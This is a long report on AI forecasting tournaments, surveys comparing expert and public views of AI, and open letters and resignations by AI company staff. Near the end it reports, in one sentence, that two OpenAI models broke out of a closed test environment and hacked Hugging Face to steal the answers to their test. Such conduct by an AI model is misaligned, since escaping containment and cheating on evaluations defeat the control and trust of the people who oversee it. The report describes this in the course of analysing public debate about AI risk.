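In the first three waves, the public expected less AI progress than the experts in 71% of the forecasts that could be compared. It also gave a large harm event little more than half the odds that experts did. Yet the public was less optimistic about AI's effects. In the eighth wave, covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over twenty years, compared with 57.5% of experts. Polls also find the public more worried than experts.

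The combination makes sense if people worry about things that the harm question doesn't cover. Two-thirds of the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 39% thought it would make them worse at making difficult decisions. People can hold those opinions without expecting superintelligence or a power grid failure. Some may even dislike AI because it seems overrated, a poor substitute that companies are pushing on everyone.

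Superforecasters, by contrast, gave the highest odds to a large harm event but were also the most positive about AI's overall effect, at almost 70%. People who expect AI to spread into everything will probably expect both more accidents and more benefits. So we can't judge how worried the public is from its low forecast of disaster, or conclude that superforecasters are pessimists from their high one.

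### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute had earlier tested whether argument could bring specialists and superforecasters closer to agreement. From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the specialists' knowledge, the superforecasters' skill and prize money for accuracy would lead teams to converge on good estimates, which did not happen.

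By the end, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the median forecast was 12% among 30 specialists and about 2% among 88 superforecasters. For extinction caused by AI, which the organizers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the median was 3% for specialists and 0.38% for superforecasters.

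After months of debate, the specialists' estimate was therefore still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Participants had a reason to take the other side seriously, because the organizers rewarded them for predicting other forecasters' answers on distant questions. The organizers used this rule because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes.

LEAP defined an AI catastrophe using the same threshold and date as the tournament. Its experts gave it a 10% chance even assuming rapid progress, while the tournament's AI specialists had given 12% without that assumption. The difference is most likely due to recruitment, because the tournament sought out people with expertise relevant to existential risk, while LEAP includes many economists and policy researchers who work on other things. Since the two figures come from different people, they don't show that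 experts became less alarmed after 2022.

In a follow-up, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute deliberately brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for cruxes, the questions with an answer due by 2030 that would change their minds the most. Without such questions, each side could learn very little from the other's mistakes before the end of the century.

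### Scoring the tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall, and the small gaps between groups could easily have come from chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have placed them around the 3rd percentile of participants.

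Although the two groups tied overall, superforecasters expected less change than specialists did, which made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, while specialists had given 24.6%. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters had expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists had expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

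Individual forecasters of either kind also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which favored these rules. A forecaster who always predicts that nothing drastic will happen can build an excellent record on such questions, but that record would be little evidence of how well they judge drastic events.

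The institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter were not clearly more or less alarmed than the others, so accuracy on these questions is little help in deciding which extinction estimates deserve extra weight.

Waiting until 2100 won't help much either in judging which group forecast better. The specialists' median forecast was a 3% chance of extinction from AI by then, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Leaving other risks aside, humanity's chance of surviving was 97% on the specialists' view and 99.62% on the superforecasters'. Survival would be only about 1.03 times as likely on the superforecasters' view, so it would be almost no evidence either way. If humanity doesn't survive, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Extinction can happen at most once, and scores can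 only separate two small probabilities when there are many similar cases to count, as there are with car crashes.

The superforecasters' earlier record doesn't fill the gap, because it rests mostly on geopolitical questions with answers due within a year or so. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. Nobody has shown that this skill extends to 78 years, or to a technology with no close precedent.

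The misses on AI are still some evidence about risk. Superforecasters who thought catastrophe unlikely *because* they expected slow progress should now raise their estimates, by the same arithmetic as the invented forecaster above. Those who thought even very capable AI would be manageable have no reason to raise theirs on these grounds. Anyone who expected models as capable as today's to have already caused a catastrophe should lower their estimate. The four measures aren't independent tests, since one general surprise about AI's abilities could explain the results on all of them.

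### Eighteen months of forecasts

A more recent comparison, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), reviews 18 months of predictions from more kinds of forecaster. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and takes part in LEAP, concluded that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, expecting much slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimated that things they said would happen in six months took six to eighteen.

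Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. AI researchers greatly underestimated progress in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize Problem in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

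Forecasts from LEAP's eighth wave look likely to prove too low even sooner. In April and May 2026, panelists forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The medians for all three groups were between 3 and 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

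Todd's ranking is less rigorous than the tournament's scores. The groups answered different questions and weren't scored by a common rule, and executives' predictions are often vague enough for a sympathetic reader to count them as correct. The conclusion also suits Todd's March 2025 argument that human-level AI by 2030 was a real possibility, although Todd is frank about personal misses in the article. Some forecasters also did well, as Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* finds that respondents to another survey, who were close to the AI safety community, were mostly right about that year's benchmarks for AI research. Todd's broad conclusion still seems sound, because the tournament found errors in the same direction and the same order between specialists and superforecasters.

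How much forecasters underestimated AI progress depends partly on how it is measured. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers, and that in data from inside OpenAI and Google, AI handles much shorter tasks in messy everyday work than the popular projections imply. Forecasters who got benchmark results wrong were still wrong, but the criticism matters to anyone using benchmarks to predict AI's effects on the world.

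### Speed and danger

The forecasts that Todd scored are mostly about what AI can do and how much money it earns. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement have been right, but points out that predicting a transformed world is a separate claim, and asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd agrees that AI has not yet had large effects on output or employment, and notes that most forecasters got this right. So the executives' good record on capabilities is weak evidence for economic predictions such as the one Anthropic's Dario Amodei made in 2025, that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

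A forecast of danger also has to assume that a very capable system will pursue harmful ends or help someone who does, and that the safeguards will fail. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and brings grave risks to humanity, has been one of the more accurate forecasts of pace, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described. Its forecasters deserve credit for that and a more careful hearing when they predict next year's capabilities, but events so far haven't tested their reasons for expecting catastrophe.

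Economists' forecasts suggest how much disagreement can remain once the speed of AI progress is settled. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Only about 3% of the specialists contacted completed the survey. As in LEAP, people disagreed more within groups than between them. Every group thought rapid progress by 2030 was the least likely of three scenarios, with an average probability of 14.0% among economists, 12.6% among superforecasters and 18.1% among the public.

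When Karger and colleagues asked everyone to assume rapid progress, the answers moved further apart. For the late 2040s, the median economist then expected the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. Differences over what highly capable AI would do to the economy explained more of the experts' disagreement than differences over how soon it would arrive. Agreement about speed would probably settle even less in the debate about AI catastrophe, because that debate has no past cases to draw on, while economists have two centuries of data on growth and new machines.

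## Surveys of the public, compared with experts

On the forecasting panels, members of the public expected less progress from AI than experts did but felt worse about its effects. Ordinary opinion polls find the same unease. Public and expert opinion are hard to compare because pollsters usually ask the two groups different questions, and small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Two studies avoid this problem by asking both groups the same questions.

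### Where experts and the public differ

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups' views for the Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington. In August 2024 Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults, whom it had recruited by picking home addresses at random. Between August and October it also surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States, found by listing authors and presenters at 21 conferences. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so the group is broader than the machine-learning authors in the AI Impacts survey. Nobody has a reliable profile of the whole profession to weight the answers against, so the expert figures describe only the people who replied.

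| Share who say | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| They are more excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11% | 47% |
| They are more concerned than excited | 51% | 15% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24% | 76% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| They are highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
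| They are highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| They are highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| They want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 55% | 57% |
| They worry more about too little regulation than too much | about 60% | 56% |

The widest gap between experts and the public, 52 points, is over whether AI will benefit them personally. Both groups could be right, because people who build or study AI for a living are better placed to gain from it than a cashier is. A third of the public said they weren't sure.

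Experts were less worried than the public about AI's effects on work and about losing human connection. The loss of human connection highly concerned 37% of experts and 57% of the public. The two groups were about equally worried about false information and bias, and only about one in ten people in each thought AI would be good for elections. More than half of each group had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively or in companies to develop it responsibly. Most experts expected AI to benefit the country, and most also feared that the government would regulate it too little, so wanting regulation is a poor measure of alarm.

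Among the experts, about 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that roughly three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would have been about 50%, still about three times the public's 17%, so the shortage of women in the field explains only a little of the gap between experts and the public.

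### Germans and specialists rate 71 futures

Pew's comparison of worries did not include extinction or loss of control. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked about both in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*. The team, at RWTH Aachen University, wrote 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". Each of 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany, rated 15 randomly chosen statements on how likely, risky and useful the development was and how good or bad it would be overall. The team converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100. Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, dates the survey to early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared.

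On average, the experts rated the developments more likely (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5) than the public did. The experts' overall rating was still slightly negative, at −4, compared with −20 for the public. These averages depend on how many grim statements the team wrote, so the differences between the groups are more informative than the scores.

The public seemed to take the worst outcomes far more seriously. It rated the likelihood that humans will lose control of AI at +18, while experts rated it at −24. For the destruction of humanity, the public's rating was −20 and the experts' was −76. But the public also rated the destruction of humanity at only −43 for how good or bad it would be, against −81 among experts. That makes it marginally *less* bad than AI deciding whom to hire and fire, which the public put at −46. (The paper's discussion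 describes the public as feeling more negative than experts about existential threats, but the ratings in its appendix run the other way.)

Few people can mean this. More likely, some respondents, who earned about one euro each, clicked through without much thought. Random clicking averages out at zero, so it pulls every rating towards the middle and makes extreme events look more probable than most people think they are. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) gives a notorious example from another subject. In a poll of people who had signed themselves up, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

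Careless answers probably don't explain the whole gap on extinction. If the public agreed with the experts but half of the respondents clicked at random, the rating for how bad extinction would be would come to about −40, close to the real figure, but the rating for likelihood would be −38, compared with the actual −20. Half is also surely too many, since the team had already removed people who rushed or failed an attention check. The German public probably did think extinction was more likely than the experts did, but these numbers don't show by how much. Only about 25 experts rated each statement, which adds to the uncertainty.

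The Aachen study also complicates Pew's finding on jobs. Experts rated both "destroys many jobs" (57 against 46) and "creates many jobs" (16 against −31) as more likely than the public did. Pew asked about the net result, and people who expect both can reasonably doubt that the total number of jobs will fall. Experts also viewed the destruction of many jobs less negatively, giving it a neutral score of +3 against the public's −34.

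Brauner and colleagues also conclude that experts give risk less weight in judging AI. When they compared individuals, perceived benefit influenced experts' overall judgments about three times as strongly as perceived risk, compared with about twice as strongly for the public. When they compared the 71 statements instead, risk carried almost the same weight in both groups. The data provide good evidence that experts see less risk, but much weaker evidence that they give less weight to the risk they see.

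The two groups largely agreed on which futures would be good and which bad, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.86. Both feared criminal misuse, which experts thought almost certain, and liked the idea of AI making medical diagnoses.

### Who is worried in 2026

The newest American polls find widespread worry about AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited, and 37% felt both equally. About 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, and 5% expected more jobs.

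Adults under 30 used to be more hopeful about AI than older adults, but 55% of them are now more concerned than excited, about the same share as among people in their thirties and forties or over 65. Mint's *73% of young Americans fear AI will mean fewer jobs* reports from the same survey that 72% to 74% of each age group under 65 expected job losses, compared with 63% of older people, many of whom are retired.

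Party differences are also modest on Pew's general question. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans are more concerned than excited about AI. A few years ago, Republicans were the more concerned party. Moderates in both parties have barely changed their views since 2023, but liberal Democrats have become more worried and conservative Republicans less so, which suggests that people are starting to base their view of AI on their politics.

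Democrats and Republicans differ more on how fast AI is developing. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About three-quarters of Democrats said too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Roughly eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers.

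Women are somewhat more worried than men. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that 55% of women and 46% of men in its 2024 survey of the public were more concerned than excited. Education seems to make less difference, at least to fears for the economy. CBS News found in October 2025 that the expectation of economic harm from AI extended across all levels of education and income.

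CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that people who expect AI to take jobs are gloomier about its other effects too. Opinions did not closely follow age or party, so expectations about jobs may be a better dividing line. People may reason from jobs to everything else, or a general dislike of AI may colour all their answers, but the poll can't separate these explanations.

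Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI by world standards. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness, often in the same people. On average, 50% said products and services using AI make them nervous. In Britain, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% said so and only 29% were excited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which combines several international surveys, finds the greatest optimism in Southeast Asia, where people also have the most trust in their own governments to regulate AI.

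Fear for jobs varies less from country to country than general unease about AI does. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports pessimism about both employment and inequality in a Pew survey of 37 countries.

### Does alarm come from ignorance?

Experts know more about AI than the public and worry less about most of it. One possible explanation, which researchers call the knowledge deficit model, is that people are alarmed because they don't understand the technology. If it were right, members of the public who know more about AI should also worry less.

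Some studies find that people with more knowledge or experience of AI view it more favorably. Brauner and colleagues cite Crockett and colleagues, who found that computer science students trusted AI more than the general public did and saw less risk in it, and Novozhilova and colleagues, who found that people more familiar with AI trust it more. In March, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 62% of those who had seen others use AI but had never used it themselves.

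Other evidence contradicts the model. Lee and colleagues, also cited by the Aachen team, found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT saw AI as riskier. They suggest that such people think about AI more critically. Adults under 30 are among the heaviest users of chatbots, yet Pew, as quoted in Mint, found them the most likely of any age group to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves. In Field's survey of specialists, those who knew the basic ideas of AI safety were more concerned than those who did not.

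The results on use can all be true at once, because young adults can use AI more than older adults and view it more negatively even if users in each age group are less negative than non-users. In an invented example, 80% of young adults and 30% of older adults use AI. Among young adults, 50% of users and 70% of non-users have a negative view of it. Among older adults, 30% of users and 50% of non-users do. Overall, 54% of young adults have a negative view, compared with 44% of older adults. Something similar could easily be happening in reality, because young people differ from older people in much more than their use of chatbots. For example, many are looking for the entry-level jobs that AI may take over first.

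Even if people who use AI more were much less worried about it, that would not prove that using AI reduces worry. Wary people may avoid chatbots. People's work may also affect both their use of AI and their opinion of it. An office worker whose employer provides a good AI tool may use it daily and like it, while a translator who has lost clients to AI has good reason to do neither. Using a chatbot also teaches people little about labour markets or about whether engineers can control much more capable systems.

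Ignorance can also make people less alarmed. In Pew's 2024 survey, only 33% of the public expected AI to reduce the number of truck-driving jobs, compared with 62% of experts. This is probably because the public has more doubts about self-driving vehicles. Only 19% of the public thought AI would be better than people at driving passengers around, compared with 51% of experts.

Experts also disagree with one another, even though they presumably know similar things. In Pew's expert sample, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in the private sector. Differences in employment, values and trust in institutions must explain some of this disagreement, and they could also explain some of the gap between experts and the public.

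The knowledge deficit model therefore seems to explain at most part of the difference. It also fits poorly with the national trend. Pew Research Center's *What the data says about Americans’ views of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, and worry rose over the same years.

### How the question changes the answer

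Roser compared five recent American surveys, choosing only those with random samples. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI, so that finding doesn't depend on how the questions were worded, though the size of the gap does.

Offering a middle option makes a large difference to survey results on AI. In May 2026 Gallup, with Bentley University, asked whether AI does more harm or more good. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten said more harm, and by Roser's account only 9% said more good, with most of the rest in between. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll without a middle option had found 55% saying more harm and 34% more good, with few people giving neither answer. Critics outnumbered supporters by more than four to one in Gallup's survey, but by less than two to one in Quinnipiac's. Part of the difference may come from the pollsters' methods, since Gallup surveyed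 people online and Quinnipiac by telephone. But many people with mixed feelings seem to lean towards "more good" if they have to choose, and a headline about a hostile public leaves them out.

Americans are also more pessimistic when asked about AI's impact on society than when asked about its impact on themselves. In February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026), 40% expected AI's impact on society to be negative and 16% expected it to be positive. For the impact on themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%.

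Some answers barely change when a survey offers "not sure" as an option. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), which offered it, reports that 63% said too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly and 16% not sure. In the AP-NORC poll, where nearly everyone gave an opinion on the pace, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. People who think AI is moving too fast seem to hold a definite opinion, while some of those who call the pace about right may just be choosing the least committal answer.

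Among the public, as among researchers, being concerned about an outcome is different from expecting it. Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but that figure doesn't show how many expected it to. Questions about likelihood can produce even larger majorities. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within twenty years, though only 43% called it very likely.

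The wording of a question can change which groups appear alarmed. In Pew's June poll, Democrats were 7 points more likely than Republicans to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 points. Wording may not be the whole cause, because the news had changed between the polls and YouGov surveys people who have signed themselves up. But a Republican could be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, perhaps because of what phones do to children, without considering its risks "very serious".

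Concern about AI has to be even stronger to show up in answers to a question about the most important problem facing the country than in answers to the UCL team's question about researchers' greatest worry, because respondents have to think of AI unprompted and put it ahead of prices, health care and everything else. By contrast, the AP-NORC question about government priorities had people rate each aim separately, so they could call nearly all of them very important.

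### Worried people who use AI every day

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing jobs to AI, including his own. He then brought up *The Terminator*, the film in which robots set out to kill everybody.

Polls suggest that many people worry more about job loss and human misuse of AI than about extinction or AI acting on its own. The Aachen team cites a 2023 study by Elsey and Moss, who found that extinction was not a prominent concern for most Americans and that people worried more about concrete matters such as losing their jobs. In the September 2026 CBS News poll, most people worried that AI might act on its own to harm humans, but an even larger share worried that humans would use it to harm one another.

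Many people use AI despite worrying about it. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% use them, and Pew Research Center (2026), which ran the survey, found that about one in four adults do so daily. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 poll, 48% of voters used AI at least monthly and 63% were extremely or very worried about it. These figures add up to 111%, so at least 11% of voters must be in both groups, and the real overlap is probably much larger. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher interviewed by the Associated Press, regularly uses AI to write assignments and is deeply concerned about its effect on children.

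Stewart's use of a chatbot is not hypocritical. Stewart would lose time by refusing to use one, and the refusal would not slow the industry down. Daily use of AI shows that people find it convenient, but it is weak evidence about whether they think the country is handling AI well.

Most people who worry about AI want someone else to take charge of it. Very few respondents in the CBS poll wanted to stop AI altogether. Most wanted development to slow down, but they also thought the United States has to develop AI to stay competitive, and faster than China. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% think the government has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

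But two-thirds of Americans don't trust the government to regulate AI, according to The Next Web, and about four in ten people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party with the issue. Voters in the Fox poll split almost evenly over whether the industry, the states or Congress should oversee the technology. Worried voters who trust no candidate on AI have little reason to base their vote on it, which may be one reason why widespread worry has so far led to little political pressure. Theusch said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

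## Open letters, resignations and statements by executives

Unlike people chosen for a poll, those who sign an open letter select themselves, and the organizers choose the wording. A signature can show that an informed person roughly agrees with the text, but even a thousand signatures can't show how common that view is among people who didn't sign. Unlike anonymous surveys, letters show what people are willing to demand in public, sometimes against their own employers.

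Four warnings between June 2024 and July 2026 drew wide attention. The people behind them wanted quite different things, and one made no demands.

### Thirteen employees ask for the right to speak

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked the companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, and to stop punishing critics by threatening money or shares they had already earned. They wanted staff to be free to criticize openly as long as they protected trade secrets, and to have an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If such channels failed, they wanted staff to be able to make confidential information about risks public without retaliation. They didn't ask anyone to slow AI development.

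Their reasoning was partly legal. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but no law yet covered many of the risks that worried this group. A company could legally do something its own staff thought reckless, and a confidentiality agreement could stop them from telling anyone outside.

Eleven of the 13 signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and the other two at Google DeepMind. Four of the five current employees and two of the eight former employees signed anonymously. Their anonymity fits the fear of retaliation the group described, but it also means outsiders can't check what nearly half of the signatories knew. Three academics, Hinton, Bengio and Russell, endorsed the letter. No politicians or celebrities signed or endorsed it.

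The risks listed in the letter range from deeper inequality to human extinction, so someone who found extinction far-fetched could still have signed it. The letter is good evidence that some insiders thought company rules were keeping the public from learning about risks, but much weaker evidence of how large those risks were.

### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* made a far more drastic demand. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement does not specify who would enforce the ban or judge whether scientists agree.

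The statement's scope is also less clear than it looks. It describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" of them. Companies would reach the press release's threshold sooner, perhaps by years.

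AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported that more than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities had signed the appeal when it launched on 22 October. Anyone could add their name, and almost 65,000 people had done so by the end of the month. The Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 signatures, of which the launch group made up about 0.5%.

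Nobody seems to have counted how many of the signatories are AI researchers. The institute's press release, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, mentions eight Nobel laureates, seven former members of Congress and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but doesn't give each group's share of the total. The laureates include a disarmament campaigner, two physicists and an economist, whose prizes don't make them experts on AI. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi lists the ten people at the top of the statement's page. Three were AI researchers (Bengio, Hinton and Russell again), two were entrepreneurs, and five came from politics, the military or the media, including Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

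That mix is useful evidence of political breadth, but it doesn't support the claim by the institute's president, Max Tegmark, that "experts want to ban it". Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That figure counts everyone in the institute's poll as an opponent of the race except the 5% who supported the current lack of regulation. In the same poll, 64% agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement.

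Several people who had issued stark warnings did not sign, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, whom the organizers quoted anyway, as Gizmodo noted. In 2015, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Their absence might mean that they preferred building the technology to banning it, even though they saw danger in it.

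The policy writer Dean Ball refused to sign. According to thezvi, he called the statement counterproductive because any real ban would need a global body with enormous power, which few people would welcome. His objection had little to do with the size of the risk. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can first establish that they share a goal and work out the means later. Tegmark added that campaigners against child labour didn't have to define "child" and "labour" before they began. Ball thought child labour was much easier to regulate. He seems right about that, but Alexander's reply still holds, since people can sign to oppose a race without endorsing a particular way of stopping it.

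### One researcher leaves Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma, who had worked on safeguards at Anthropic for two years, left on 9 February 2026. In the resignation letter, published as *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote, "The world is in peril," and added that the peril comes "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a whole series of connected crises. Sharma gave no probability and did not ask anyone to act. After leaving, Sharma planned to write and perhaps study poetry.

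The letter does criticize life inside the company, where Sharma said staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Sharma had set out the details in internal documents but couldn't share them because of confidentiality agreements, a problem similar to the one the 13 employees had described in 2024. Readers learn that a safety researcher saw such pressures, but not what they were or whether anyone gave in to them.

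Jan Leike was more specific when he resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", a claim about one employer that colleagues could confirm or dispute. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post and roughly 1 million for Sharma's letter. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in the same month as Leike. Both now work at other companies that develop advanced AI, so leaving one laboratory over safety doesn't have to mean rejecting AI development altogether.

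### More than 1,000 employees ask for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories want the US government to back international work on methods and institutions that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They fear that AI systems will soon do most AI research and that abilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories want a way for everyone to slow down together if that becomes necessary. This is a more modest request than the call for a slowdown described in headlines.

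The letter followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test they were taking (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. About 47% worked at Anthropic, 29% at OpenAI, 17% at Google and 5% at Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. All were company staff, but not all were AI researchers. The list includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer, and many signatories gave no job title or only "Member of Technical Staff".

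This is the only letter for which we can estimate what share of eligible people signed. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes Andrew Trask, who divided the number of signatures on the first evening by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
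| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

The figure for Google is probably too high, because some signatories work in other parts of Google, such as its cloud business, while the employee count is far too small to cover the whole company. All three shares would be higher if they counted only senior researchers. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several of Anthropic's co-founders.

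Even at Anthropic, about nine in ten employees had not signed on the first day. Some signed later. Others may have disagreed, thought the text too weak, or disliked signing petitions. The list of signatures doesn't show how many employees agree with the letter, because we don't know what share of those who agree signed it. If half did, OpenAI's 3.3% implies that about 7% of its employees agree, but if only one in ten did, it implies that about a third agree.

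The same problem affects comparisons between companies. Anthropic's staff may be three times as worried as OpenAI's, or they may have found it easier to sign a letter their chief executive had signed. Both companies endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, as Axios reports in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing it was therefore a much smaller act of dissent than signing the 2024 letter. *Regardless of X, you can still just sign*, a post addressed to laboratory staff about the 2025 statement, urges people who agree to sign, partly because doing so makes things easier for colleagues who already have.

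The comments that seventy people added are more informative than the signatures. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option to slow down. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Ball, by now at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but signed because having no plan for one would be negligent. This is consistent with the earlier refusal, since the new letter asks for preparation rather than a ban.

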